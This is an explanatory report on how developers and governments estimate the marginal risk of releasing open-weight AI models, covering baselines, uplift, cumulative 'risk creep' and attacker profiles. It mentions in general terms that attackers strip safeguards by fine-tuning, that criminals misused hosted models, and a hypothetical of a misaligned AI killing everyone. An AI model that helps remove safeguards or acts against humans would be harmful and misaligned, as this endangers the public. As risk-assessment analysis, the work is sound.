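# Estimating what attackers could do without a model release

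## What does it mean to ask what attackers could do without a release?

Before an AI developer releases a model, it usually tries to judge how much the model would help people who mean harm, such as criminals who break into computer networks or a group trying to make a biological weapon. Governments make the same judgement when they decide whether to restrict a release. Attackers already have search engines, textbooks, hacking tools and other AI models, so judging how much the new model would help means comparing what they could do with it to what they could do without it. Researchers can test the new model, but once it is released they cannot observe what attackers could have done without it, so they have to estimate that from indirect evidence.

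Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, had to make this comparison in October 2026. Its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had become good at attacking software as well as writing it. Moonshot wanted to publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone could run and modify it. The company trained the version meant for release without material related to cyberattacks. It wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as Baptista reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot offered the model immediately through its own apps and service and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed that the company published them.

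Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot measured the effect of the data removal. An AI agent received a short hint, along with the source code and compiled program of widely used software such as the Linux kernel, and had to exploit a flaw to run code of its own choosing. A version trained with that data left in solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. By Moonshot's count, its previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3%, and V4.1-Flash, a rival open model from DeepSeek, scored 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

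How much the release added depends on which of these scores represents the world without it. An attacker who would otherwise have had only K3 gained a model that scores almost 48 points higher. For an attacker who could already use V4.1-Flash, the best available score did not change, although the uncut version would have raised it by about five points. The gap between 90.5% and 81% measures the effect of the data removal, not what attackers would have had if Moonshot had kept the weights private. According to Maier, Moonshot defended the release with a different comparison, saying that K3.1 Pro was still behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months.

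### The terms

An attacker's *counterfactual access* is the set of capabilities the attacker would have without the release. The *baseline* that an assessor measures the release against is the whole situation without it, including the defences in place. An assessor might take as the baseline today's tools, the closed models already on sale, or the models that rivals will probably publish within a year.

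*Marginal risk* is the risk with the release minus the risk in the baseline. *Absolute risk* is the total risk once the release has happened, whatever its source. If attackers are already well equipped, a release may add almost nothing to a danger that is already large. The total can also climb over a long run of releases that each add only a little. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

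*Uplift* is the improvement in a person's performance at a task that comes from access to a model. A chemistry student who can complete a laboratory protocol with a model's help, but not without it, has received uplift. Whether that produces any risk depends on how many people with the same skills want to hurt someone, and on what other obstacles they face.

### Open-weight and closed release

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Users reach a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can watch what they do and cut them off. Many arrangements fall in between, such as access for vetted researchers only, but the developer's loss of control when the weights are published matters most for misuse. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the developer of an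 open model does not, by default, see anyone use it and cannot revoke the copies already made.

Publication also weakens a model's *safeguards*, the measures that stop it from helping with harm. A closed model can have trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and limits on who gets an account. Only the trained refusals are reliably released with the weights, and an attacker can remove them by *fine-tuning*, or training the model further, at a small fraction of the cost of making it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the safeguards of open-weight models are much easier to remove than those of closed ones. It adds that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, so an open release can widen access to other systems.

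Still, not everyone who can download a model's weights can run them. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on one's own machines takes at least eight top-end processors, which cost more than $200,000, even with the weights compressed. Kimi K3 has about seven times as many parameters. However, attackers can rent hardware instead of buying it, and they can use models that others have modified. Tse and colleagues expect only well-resourced groups to be able to fine-tune the largest models, but one such group can strip the safeguards and publish the result for others to run.

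Because released weights cannot be recalled, a mistaken estimate can do harm for longer. Suppose a developer wrongly thinks its model adds little for attackers. If the model is closed, the developer may notice the abuse and block the accounts, tighten the filters or withdraw the model, so the mistake lasts for weeks or months. If the weights are open, it lasts for as long as the model is useful to attackers. Holding back a model that would have been harmless also hurts people who wanted to use it, including defenders, but the developer can end that harm by publishing later. Tse and colleagues call open release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model but cannot undo the release.

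How much the permanence of released weights matters also depends on what attackers could do without the release. If they would have obtained an equally capable model six months later anyway, much of what the release added disappears after six months, even though the weights remain available.

Developers can give themselves some time to check a model before they publish its weights. Z.AI let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model first, then offered it more widely as a hosted service, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. No rule required that order, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight policy in several jurisdictions, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly.

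### The calculation

The basic formula takes one group of attackers at a time, since a state agency and a bored teenager have different alternatives. For a group $g$, let $N_g$ be the number of attempts it makes in a year in the baseline, $p_g$ the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $H_g$ the average harm of a success. Expected harm from that group is the product of the three. Let the same letters with a prime stand for the values with the release. Then

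$$\text{marginal risk} = \sum_g \left( N'_g\, p'_g\, H'_g - N_g\, p_g\, H_g \right).$$

Suppose a group makes 100 attempts a year and 1% of them succeed, which gives one expected success a year. If a release raises the chance of success to 1.5%, the group can expect 1.5 successes, so the release has added 0.5. Now suppose the release also draws in people who would not have tried before, and attempts rise to 120. Expected successes become 120 × 0.015 = 1.8, so the release has added 0.8. An assessor who looked only at the chance of success would have missed 0.3 of that 0.8, more than a third of the effect.

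Whether 0.8 extra successes a year is tolerable depends on $H$, the harm per success. For petty fraud that rate would hardly matter, but for an engineered pandemic even a thousandth of it would be alarming. A release can also change $H$, for instance if the model lets an intruder reach more machines before anyone notices. But Moonshot argued that open weights help organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review. If they repair the flaws they find, $p'$ will be lower than it would otherwise have been, and perhaps lower than $p$ for some groups, so the marginal risk could be negative.

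The baseline values change over time, because an attacker without the model keeps looking for a substitute. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, makes this part precise. Each group waits a random time for an adequate substitute, which it might steal, buy through an intermediary, train from the answers of a hosted model or download from a competitor. If the substitute arrives at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per year, the chance that the group still lacks one after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. An immediate release that gives the group extra capability $q$ therefore adds, in expectation at time $t$,

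$$q\,e^{-\lambda t}.$$

Commey gives sophisticated adversaries an illustrative rate of 0.95, which means an average wait of just over a year. At that rate, the release still accounts for 39% of $q$ after one year and 15% after two. Opportunists have neither the money nor the contacts to chase substitutes, so their rate is near zero and the release adds nearly the whole of $q$ whatever the date. Defenders with few resources have a rate of 0.70, so the release still accounts for about half of $q$ after one year. In this model, withholding a release delays small defenders longer than it delays the best-equipped attackers. It mainly prevents an increase in the number of low-resource people who can act at all, which is the increase from 100 attempts to 120 in the invented example.

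In Commey's model, either releasing or withholding can be better once the analysis counts misuse by opportunists and a separate one-time penalty for irreversible releases. For simplicity, it assumes that a group either has an adequate substitute or has none, and that groups acquire substitutes independently, which rules out a single leak that equips everyone at once. What counts as adequate also depends on the task. An AI model may replace another for finding software flaws but be useless for carrying out an intrusion on its own.

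### Where the approach came from

Judging open models by the risk they add became a prominent idea in early 2024, when the leading open models were from the generation of Meta's Llama 2. Kapoor and colleagues adapted threat modelling, a method from computer security, into six steps. An assessor identifies the threat and who is behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, gives evidence of the risk open models add, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

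Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to automated searching for software flaws by attackers ranging from lone hackers to states. Programs that search for flaws had existed for years, and so had layered defences and bounties for people who report flaws. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search with open models, and they expected the same models to help defenders, so they rated the marginal risk as low. One assumption they listed was that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. They also applied the steps to sexual images made of real people without their consent, and found that the marginal risk was already considerable. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open image models ran on a phone and needed far less skill.

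Kapoor and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of misuse with the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. In their view, an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but it cannot show on its own whether open models have increased the risk. They also did not offer the six steps as a full method for release decisions, since the steps include no way to weigh benefits against risks and cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of.

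Later that year the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) adopted the approach in a report on models with widely available weights, which a presidential order had required. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for open weights than for closed models, greater than the risk from other technologies such as search engines, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation. It also warned that the existence of other equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

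The report also noted that researchers mostly study models that have already been released. Their results help describe the baseline but cannot show in advance what the next model will add. NTIA feared that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release. By then, it is too late to restrict open weights. Two years later, Tse and colleagues still found that most evaluations did not systematically compare models with a baseline.

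### What evidence fills in the formula

Assessors draw on three kinds of evidence. One is the *uplift trial*, an experiment that compares people who have a model with people who do not, on a task that resembles part of an attack. It gives the change from $p$ to $p'$, or at least the change at one step of the attack, for people like the participants.

In a fine-tuning study, researchers act as attackers would. They train the model to stop refusing, sometimes train it further on the harmful task, and then measure what it can do. The result is evidence about $p'$ for attackers who would go to the same trouble, and the cost of the study indicates which groups those are. Tse and colleagues want such tests before every frontier open-weight release, because testing the model as published gives only a lower bound on what someone could get it to do.

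The rest of the baseline comes from assessing who the attacking groups are, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) is one attempt to make this work systematic for open-weight models. Assessors also need to know how good the attackers' current tools are. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST, provided such evidence when it tested Kimi K3 against GLM-5.2, which had the strongest cyber skills of any open-weight model as of June 2026. K3 performed better.

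The hardest quantity to estimate is $N'$, the number of attempts after the release. In an uplift trial, the experimenters assign the task, so participants don't decide whether to become attackers. Fine-tuning studies can show that an attack has become easier, but not how many more people will attempt it as a result. Records of past attacks describe people who acted without the model. Assessors therefore have to estimate $N'$ largely by judgement.

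## Which baseline should a release be compared with?

To estimate how many attacks would succeed without a release, assessors first have to decide which AI models, if any, attackers would have without it. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the result depended on whether attackers already had V4.1-Flash or only K3. Assessors can also use a baseline with no AI, or one that includes models nobody has published yet.

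Developers have not settled on one baseline. The review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found them using human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and their competitors' models. Human performance helps an assessor judge whether a model can stand in for an expert, but it does not describe what attackers have. The other baselines each describe some version of the world without the release.

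### Six candidates

Comparing a release with a baseline of **no AI at all**, in which attackers have only the internet and textbooks, shows how much AI as a whole has changed what they can do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as the usual choice in uplift studies of biological and cyber risks, which compare a model's answers with what people can find by searching the web. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates its no-AI baseline from past attack rates, incident reports and case studies, and has specialists review each scenario.

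*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares a baseline in which attackers make no significant use of AI with a world in which every attacker in the scenario uses it fully. The difference is an estimate of everything AI adds, so an assessor cannot attribute it to any single release.

One possible baseline is the AI models available at a fixed past date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses this kind of baseline in its threshold for new types of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it for work that would "otherwise" require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote says "otherwise" could mean, for example, in a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. The comparison shows how much AI progress since that date has increased what attackers can do,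 and the baseline stays the same from year to year.

Comparing a release with **the developer's own previous model** shows what changed in one round of development, which helps the developer decide whether last year's safety tests still hold. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, compared an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the earlier version in 2024. But attackers can also use other companies' products. And if the previous model was dangerous, the baseline already includes a risk that the developer created.

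A release can be compared with **the best open-weight model now available**. This baseline shows what attackers can do today with a model that nobody monitors or can withdraw. It is the most like-for-like comparison for a new open-weight release, but it leaves out what attackers can get from closed models.

**Rivals' closed models, with their safeguards.** The assessor needs to know what the rival's model can do and also how much of that an attacker can get past the refusals, filters and account checks, which is easy to overlook. Tse and colleagues recommend matching precautions to how an open-weight model compares with the closed frontier: the most intensive evaluation for a model that exceeds it, standard protocols for one that equals it, and lighter measures for one well below. On that scale, a model can move into a lighter class just because closed models improved, even if safeguards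 kept attackers from using the improvement. They partly correct for this elsewhere by asking developers to set lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones.

An assessor can compare a release with **the world expected some months ahead** to estimate how long the release's effect will last. This comparison depends on a forecast of what other developers will do, and they may be making the same forecast about the developer of this model.

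### One release, six results

Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a new model. (All the numbers here are invented.) The developer's tests suggest that a small criminal group using the model would succeed in 12% of attempts to break into a certain kind of company network. The developer allows a release to add no more than 1.5 percentage points to the success rate. In each row of the table, attackers have internet access and only the tools named.

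| Baseline | Success without the release | Added by the release | Within the 1.5-point limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 10 points | No |
| Best models of 2023 | 3% | 9 points | No |
| Developer's previous model | 7% | 5 points | No |
| Best open-weight model today | 11% | 1 point | Yes |
| Rivals' closed models, with safeguards | 8% | 4 points | No |
| World expected in nine months | 13% | 0 points | Yes |

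Every row uses the same model and the same test. The developer could cite a respectable comparison to support either publishing the weights or withholding them.

Some rows are better than others for deciding about this release, though. Real attackers can choose among everything available today, so their counterfactual access is at least as good as the best single option, the open-weight model at 11%. The 8% row understates what they have. An assessor could also overstate it. Suppose the rival's closed model would give 15% success with its safeguards removed. If the assessor used that figure, the new release would seem to add nothing, although attackers cannot get the 15%.

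In the last row, a rival's expected release would raise attackers' success rate to 13% in nine months, after which the new model adds nothing. Until then, the new model adds one percentage point. If the group makes 1,000 attempts a year, that comes to about 7.5 extra successful break-ins before the rival's release. An assessor who looks only at the success rate nine months from now will miss them.

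### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) divides baselines into two types. A *pre-AI* baseline excludes modern AI systems, as in the paper's example of a world with only 2023-level technology. A *post-AI* baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The first two rows of the table are therefore pre-AI, even though the best models of 2023 were already capable chatbots. The best open-weight model and rivals' closed models together make up a post-AI baseline. A developer's previous model fits neither type well unless it is the most dangerous model available, and a forecast falls outside both types.

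Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' published safety policies and found that the companies did not consistently specify which type of baseline they were using. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest American developers, described a similar mix of baselines in a 2025 report on risk thresholds. At that time Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model, before counting safeguards. Microsoft compared its models with currently available tools, including open-weight models. Meta looked for "net new" outcomes that nobody could achieve with existing resources, including other frontier models. Amazon asked whether a model gave material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools". Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, could say only that Amazon's phrase might include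 other AI models.

The wording matters because developers attach consequences to it. Two companies could test the model in the table, agree that it brings success to 12%, and both apply a rule against "significant" uplift. If they used different baselines, one would find an increase of nine or ten percentage points and the other an increase of one. A reader who saw only their conclusions would think they disagreed about the model.

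*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If the baseline rises over time, percentages also make the same absolute increase look smaller for later releases. Adding one percentage point to attackers' success rate is a 50% increase from a baseline of 2%, but only a 17% increase from a baseline of 6%.

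### How small additions accumulate

Alaga and Chen worry most about what happens if developers shift towards post-AI baselines. Each release would then become part of the baseline for the next, so every model could look safe in its own assessment while the total risk grew to an unacceptable level.

In another invented example, an attack succeeds 2% of the time before any of the models exist. Developers release five models one after another, and each raises the success rate by one percentage point. The limit is again 1.5 points per release.

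The first model raises the success rate from 2% to 3%, which is within the limit. The second raises it from 3% to 4% and also passes. By the fifth release the baseline is 6%, the new model raises the rate to 7%, and the assessor again records an increase of one point. All five models pass, but attackers now succeed three and a half times as often as at the start. At 1,000 attempts a year, successes rise from 20 to 70. If a developer had released the fifth model first, it would have added five points and failed.

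The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", in which small increases that each stay under a threshold compound into a large one. Williams and colleagues call it a "boiling frog" dynamic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the same warning to successive open-weight releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* goes further and rejects as a "slippery slope" any policy that makes an open-weight release depend on comparison with the previous one. The objection is stronger for open weights because no developer can lower the baseline again by withdrawing a model.

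The post *marginal risk is bs*, from the newsletter The Real AI, adds that developers can get around a per-release limit on added risk by splitting an increase that would exceed it across several releases. It also argues that the problem grows with the number of developers, since ten companies each adding 1% in a month produce a 10% increase.

That last calculation is correct only if the increases build on one another. Suppose ten developers publish equally capable models on the same day, and each model alone would raise an attacker's chance of success from 2% to 3%. An attacker usually needs only one of them, so the chance may still be about 3% after all ten releases. In the five-release example, the total reaches 7% because each model is better than the one before. The example also assumes that defences stay the same. If companies repaired their networks between releases, the baseline for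 the fifth model might be well below 6%, and an assessor who kept using the old figures would overstate the total.

So accumulation is not automatic. But developers mostly publish a new model because it is better than the old ones, and there is no reason to expect defences to improve just enough each time to cancel the effect.

### What a single developer can change

The case for a post-AI baseline is that it measures the difference a developer's own decision makes. When the fifth developer decides whether to publish, the first four models are already in circulation, so holding back the fifth would keep attackers at 6% rather than return them to 2%.

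Suppose a sixth model gives attackers the same 7% success rate as the fifth. Compared with the original 2%, it appears to add five points and fails by a wide margin. But if attackers can already use the fifth model just as easily, withholding the sixth will prevent no attacks and will only deprive legitimate users of it. Comparison with a pre-AI baseline gives the same result for this release as for one that really would add five points.

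I think this reply is right about the sixth model, under some conditions. Williams and colleagues list three that must hold for a second, equally capable model to add nothing to misuse. Attackers must know that the first model can help them. A criminal who already uses a well-known company's products may never discover that an obscure model would serve better. Attackers must also be able to switch to the first model without much trouble. Finally, they must gain nothing from using the two models together, which Williams and colleagues think is unlikely because models often have complementary strengths. If the first model is closed and the second is open, the closed model's developer must also not cut attackers off later.

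The reply is weaker when risks come from separate sources. *marginal risk is bs* compares AI developers to a laboratory with a 1% monthly chance of causing a pandemic, and asks whether that becomes acceptable once a second laboratory is equally careless. It does not, and a correct marginal calculation would not excuse the laboratory either. If the leaks are independent, the two laboratories together have a 1.99% monthly chance of causing at least one pandemic, so the second adds 0.99 percentage points, almost its full 1%. Separate sources of accidents mostly add to the total risk, unlike a second tool for the same attack, which mostly replaces the first.

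A commenter on the post pointed out how much this depends on the size of the risk. In their scenario, each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, and whichever system comes first has a 90% chance of being misaligned enough to do it. With two developers, the chance of disaster is 86.4%, and a third raises it by only 2.88 points, to 89.28%. The author conceded that the original argument was too simple, but said it works better when the individual risks are small.

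None of this justifies the rule that allowed all five models. The sixth model was harmless because it added nothing, but each of the first five added a point. The post-AI baseline measured those additions correctly, and they account for the full five-point rise in the total. The mistake was to test each one against a limit without counting the earlier ones. A developer who accepts the causal argument still has to explain why one more point is tolerable when four other developers have just added a point each under the same limit.

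If a government is deciding on a rule that could have stopped all five releases, the relevant baseline is the world without any of them, where attackers succeed 2% of the time. The fifth developer and the government can both be right to use different baselines because they control different things.

Forecasts widen the gap between individual and collective choices. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if developers include their competitors' expected systems in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Suppose two developers have equivalent models, and releasing either would add five points to the risk. Each predicts that the other will publish next month, concludes that its own release adds only a month of risk, and publishes. Both predictions come true, but only because each developer acts on its own. If they had agreed to wait, attackers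 would have gained nothing from either model.

### Reporting both baselines

A developer can report the increase over both baselines, since they serve different purposes. For the fifth release, it would report an increase of one point over what attackers can do now and five points over what they could do before the series began. The developer can use the first figure to help decide whether to publish this model and the second to judge whether the releases together have become dangerous.

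As a more modest first step, Alaga and Chen ask developers to state which baseline they use and disclose more about the factors behind the risk. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic's 2026 policy commits it to a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and assesses both overall and marginal risk. This moves the assessment away from individual launches. Tse and colleagues similarly want open-weight developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend in capabilities calls for a different release threshold.

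Double reporting takes less work than the other remedies, and it would have exposed the problem by the second or third release in the example. It would not have stopped the fourth, because a developer can publish an alarming cumulative figure and still approve its next model based on the marginal one. One company's report may also miss much of the accumulation if its rivals released most of the models. And the pre-AI figure will become harder to estimate as attackers adopt AI, because records of recent attacks will reflect its use.

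### Fixing the date

A developer could instead keep the 1.5-point limit but always measure from the original 2%. The first model would pass at 3%. The second would bring the total increase to two points and fail, so the series would end there.

The Frontier Model Forum objects to a fixed historical standard for several reasons. It could handicap a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and a company might be unable to sustain it without industry-wide or international standards. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If criminals began selling a better conventional hacking kit, a developer that still measured from old attack rates would attribute the kit's effect to its model.

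Anthropic's footnote suggests a way to avoid that last objection. It fixes only the AI models at 2023, so an assessor can include the new hacking kit in the baseline and leave out the new AI. Nobody can observe such a world, so the assessor has to estimate what attackers would be doing with today's conventional tools and AI from 2023.

The competitive objection is harder to answer. Once other developers have taken attackers to 7%, a company that measures from 2% will have to reject every model that reaches 7%, including the harmless sixth one. A fixed-date baseline therefore works best early in a series, or when the same rule binds everyone. After that, it still shows the total change but is a poor guide to what one more release will do. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers commit to standards at least as strict as those prevailing in the industry and share enough information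 about their safeguards for others to check them. That might slow a race to lower standards, but the industry could meet this commitment throughout the five-release example.

### A ceiling on absolute risk

Other industries set limits on the risk itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. The aviation limit applies even if a new aircraft is only slightly more dangerous than the last.

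Europe's transport industry uses a comparative rule, known by its French initials GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing state of the art. Because GAMAB permits no increase in danger, danger cannot increase over a succession of systems that each satisfy it. GAMAB therefore doesn't support a marginal limit for AI that allows some increase with each release, such as the 1.5 points allowed in the five-release example.

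With a ceiling of 5% in that example, the first three models would pass and the fourth would fail. The ceiling stops the total from growing further, which neither double reporting nor a per-release limit can do. But the fourth model would fail even though it adds no more risk than the first, because the earlier releases had used up the allowance. Developers who expected this would have a reason to publish early. *marginal risk is bs* suggests instead capping how fast a developer may increase marginal risk, which would remove the advantage of taking small steps. To restrain the total, though, the cap would have to cover all developers together, and even then it would only slow the rise.

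A ceiling also requires a number that nobody can estimate well. Williams and colleagues point out that absolute risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context. Aircraft makers have long records of component failures, and each aircraft has an operator whom a regulator can ground. Attackers' success, by contrast, depends on every model in circulation, how well defenders respond and how many people try. Most AI developers instead set capability thresholds, using what a model can do as a stand-in for the harm it might cause.

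Even a company that wanted to keep the total risk below a ceiling might be unable to. In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic committed to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. It gave up that unilateral commitment in 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its policy now separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. That may not have been the right response, but a ceiling on the combined risk does need someone with authority over all the developers who contribute to it.

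Alaga and Chen also recommend that developers prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Developers of closed models could strengthen safeguards or withdraw the models. If open-weight models have already raised attackers' capabilities above the ceiling, refusing the next release will not lower them. The remaining options are to make attacks harder to carry out, catch more of the people who attempt them, or limit the damage when they succeed.

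## Who are the attackers, and what can they already do?

Two attackers who can download the same AI models may still have very different counterfactual access. A state weapons programme employs specialists, runs laboratories and can spend years on a problem, so a model that explains standard laboratory methods may add nothing to it. The same model could greatly expand what a novice can do. Partly for this reason, Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, concentrates on individuals and groups of up to five people. They are among the attackers least able to succeed today, so AI could make more of a difference to them.

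Powerful attackers may also be able to steal a model that its developer keeps closed. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, sorted potential thieves into five tiers of operational capacity:

1. amateurs
2. professionals making an opportunistic attempt, such as one person skilled in information security with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment
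3. crime syndicates and insiders
4. leading cyber-capable institutions running a standard operation
5. the top cyber-capable institutions running an operation they treat as a top priority

RAND wrote the tiers to help developers decide how well to guard their weights, and its *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* reuses them for protecting research secrets. The tiers also matter for release decisions. An agency in the fifth tier may already have a copy of a closed model when the developer considers publishing it, so publication would give it little. An amateur may have no other way to get a copy that nobody monitors.

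### Six attributes of an attacker

Each RAND tier bundles skill, staff, money and time, so someone with a doctorate and no money doesn't fit easily into any of them. James Zhang's 2026 master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, separates these attributes so that an assessor can set each one independently. Infrastructure has four tiers and the other attributes have five. The table gives the lowest, third and highest tier of each.

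| Attribute | Lowest tier | Third tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | Types prompts into existing products | Builds tools and workflows around a model | Does what the field had thought impossible |
| Prior domain knowledge | Nothing relevant | Some specific expertise, enough to plan an approach | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | One to four people who do everything | 12 to 30 people with defined roles | 100 or more people, with an institutional memory |
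| Infrastructure | What anyone can buy or download | Its own purpose-built facilities | Large facilities sustained over time |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | A week to a month | Six months or more |

Zhang based the money tiers on what attackers have spent, in 2026 dollars. Of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. An evaluation that gives the attacker $1 million therefore assumes a budget that is very unusual for a terrorist, but not for a criminal gang or state agency.

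One of Zhang's worked examples is a criminal group of five people who want money. They can build software around an AI model but cannot alter its weights. They understand hacking in general and can follow a procedure, but they know little about any particular target. They have an informal leader and no fixed roles. They use commercial hacking tools and rented servers, and they have between $50,000 and $1 million. They spend between a day and a week on a job before moving on.

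An assessor can work out from the profile much of what this group would have access to without the new model. The group can afford to rent hardware for a strong open-weight model. Its members can't strip out the safeguards themselves, but they can download a copy that someone else has modified. A fair baseline has to include both the hardware and the modified model. The group lacks knowledge of the target and the time to acquire it, so a new model would help most if it could research a company's systems and suggest a method within the week. To test that, researchers could recruit teams of about five people with similar skills, give every team the tools the group already has and a one-week deadline, and let only some teams use the new model.

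Changing one attribute of the attackers can change the estimate. If the same five people were willing to spend six months on a target, they could learn about it without help, and the model might only save them time.

Zhang's other example is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone and has access to a university laboratory and several months to spend, but has less than $1,000 and little experience of AI. This person already knows textbook biology, so testing a model's knowledge of it would reveal little about how much the model would help them. Zhang suggests testing the model's help with planning instead, and recruiting participants with real expertise. An assessor who called both the gang and the graduate "moderately capable" might run the wrong test for one of them.

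These profiles describe capacity and leave out motive. They can help an assessor estimate $p$, the chance that an attempt succeeds, but not $N$, the number of attempts.

### How developers describe the attacker

Zhang also collected every description of an attacker in the safety policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026. The survey covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

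The coding company Magic gave one of the fullest descriptions of an attacker: a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Amazon's policy assumes a cyberattacker with an undergraduate-level understanding of the field, but doesn't specify a budget or deadline. Microsoft defines an expert in weapons as someone with a relevant PhD, then refers to a "low-skilled actor" in cyberattacks without defining the term. Meta's cyber threshold specifies how long a task would take a team of human experts, but doesn't describe the attacker. Anthropic's policy describes several kinds of attacker for chemical and biological weapons, but none for cyberattacks. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia don't describe an attacker in either field.

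Most of the detailed descriptions of attackers come from developers of closed models. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which publish their weights, have disclosed little about which attackers they consider, although they have the least chance to correct a mistake after release.

Several of the same policies promise realistic testing. OpenAI, for example, wants its testers to approximate the high end of the effort attackers would put into getting results from a model. But Zhang argues that a test can be realistic only for a particular attacker. Attackers differ, for instance, in how many attempts they can make. Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 3% of independent tries. Its chance of solving the task at least once is 14% with five tries and 95% with a hundred. A patient group with money for computing might make a hundred attempts, while a group whose failures set off alarms on the victim's network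 might get only a few. Moonshot allowed Kimi K3.1 Pro three attempts per task, and whether that was too many or too few depends on which group the score is meant to represent.

The omission is another reason developers' baselines can differ. Even if two developers agree on which AI models attackers already have, one may assume the attacker is an undergraduate and the other a team of professionals.

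### Past attacks

To fill in a profile, assessors need evidence about real attackers, such as past cases that show what people managed to do with the tools of their time. According to Righetti, Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, which lies between the estimates for South Africa's and Iraq's biological weapons programmes. The cult still failed several times to produce biological agents such as anthrax before it turned to sarin. Aum had money, members and time, so its failure suggests that skill was the obstacle. But Aum is only one case, and it worked with the biology of the early 1990s.

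There are few other cases to check it against. *Going Viral*, an article from CTC at West Point, a US military centre for research on terrorism, drew on a database of 107 bioterrorist incidents as of 2017 and called the record relatively meagre. Such a database also misses people who gave up quietly, so it is little help in estimating how many considered an attack and found it too hard.

Past cases also leave out people who would attack only if it became easier. *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* expects more such attackers as making a pandemic weapon takes less knowledge, talent and money.

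### What AI companies and investigators see

Developers of closed models can watch attackers who use their services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. CyberScoop highlighted another, run by Chinese undergraduates, which produced software exploits. Anthropic concluded that investigators can no longer judge who is behind an attack by how sophisticated it is.

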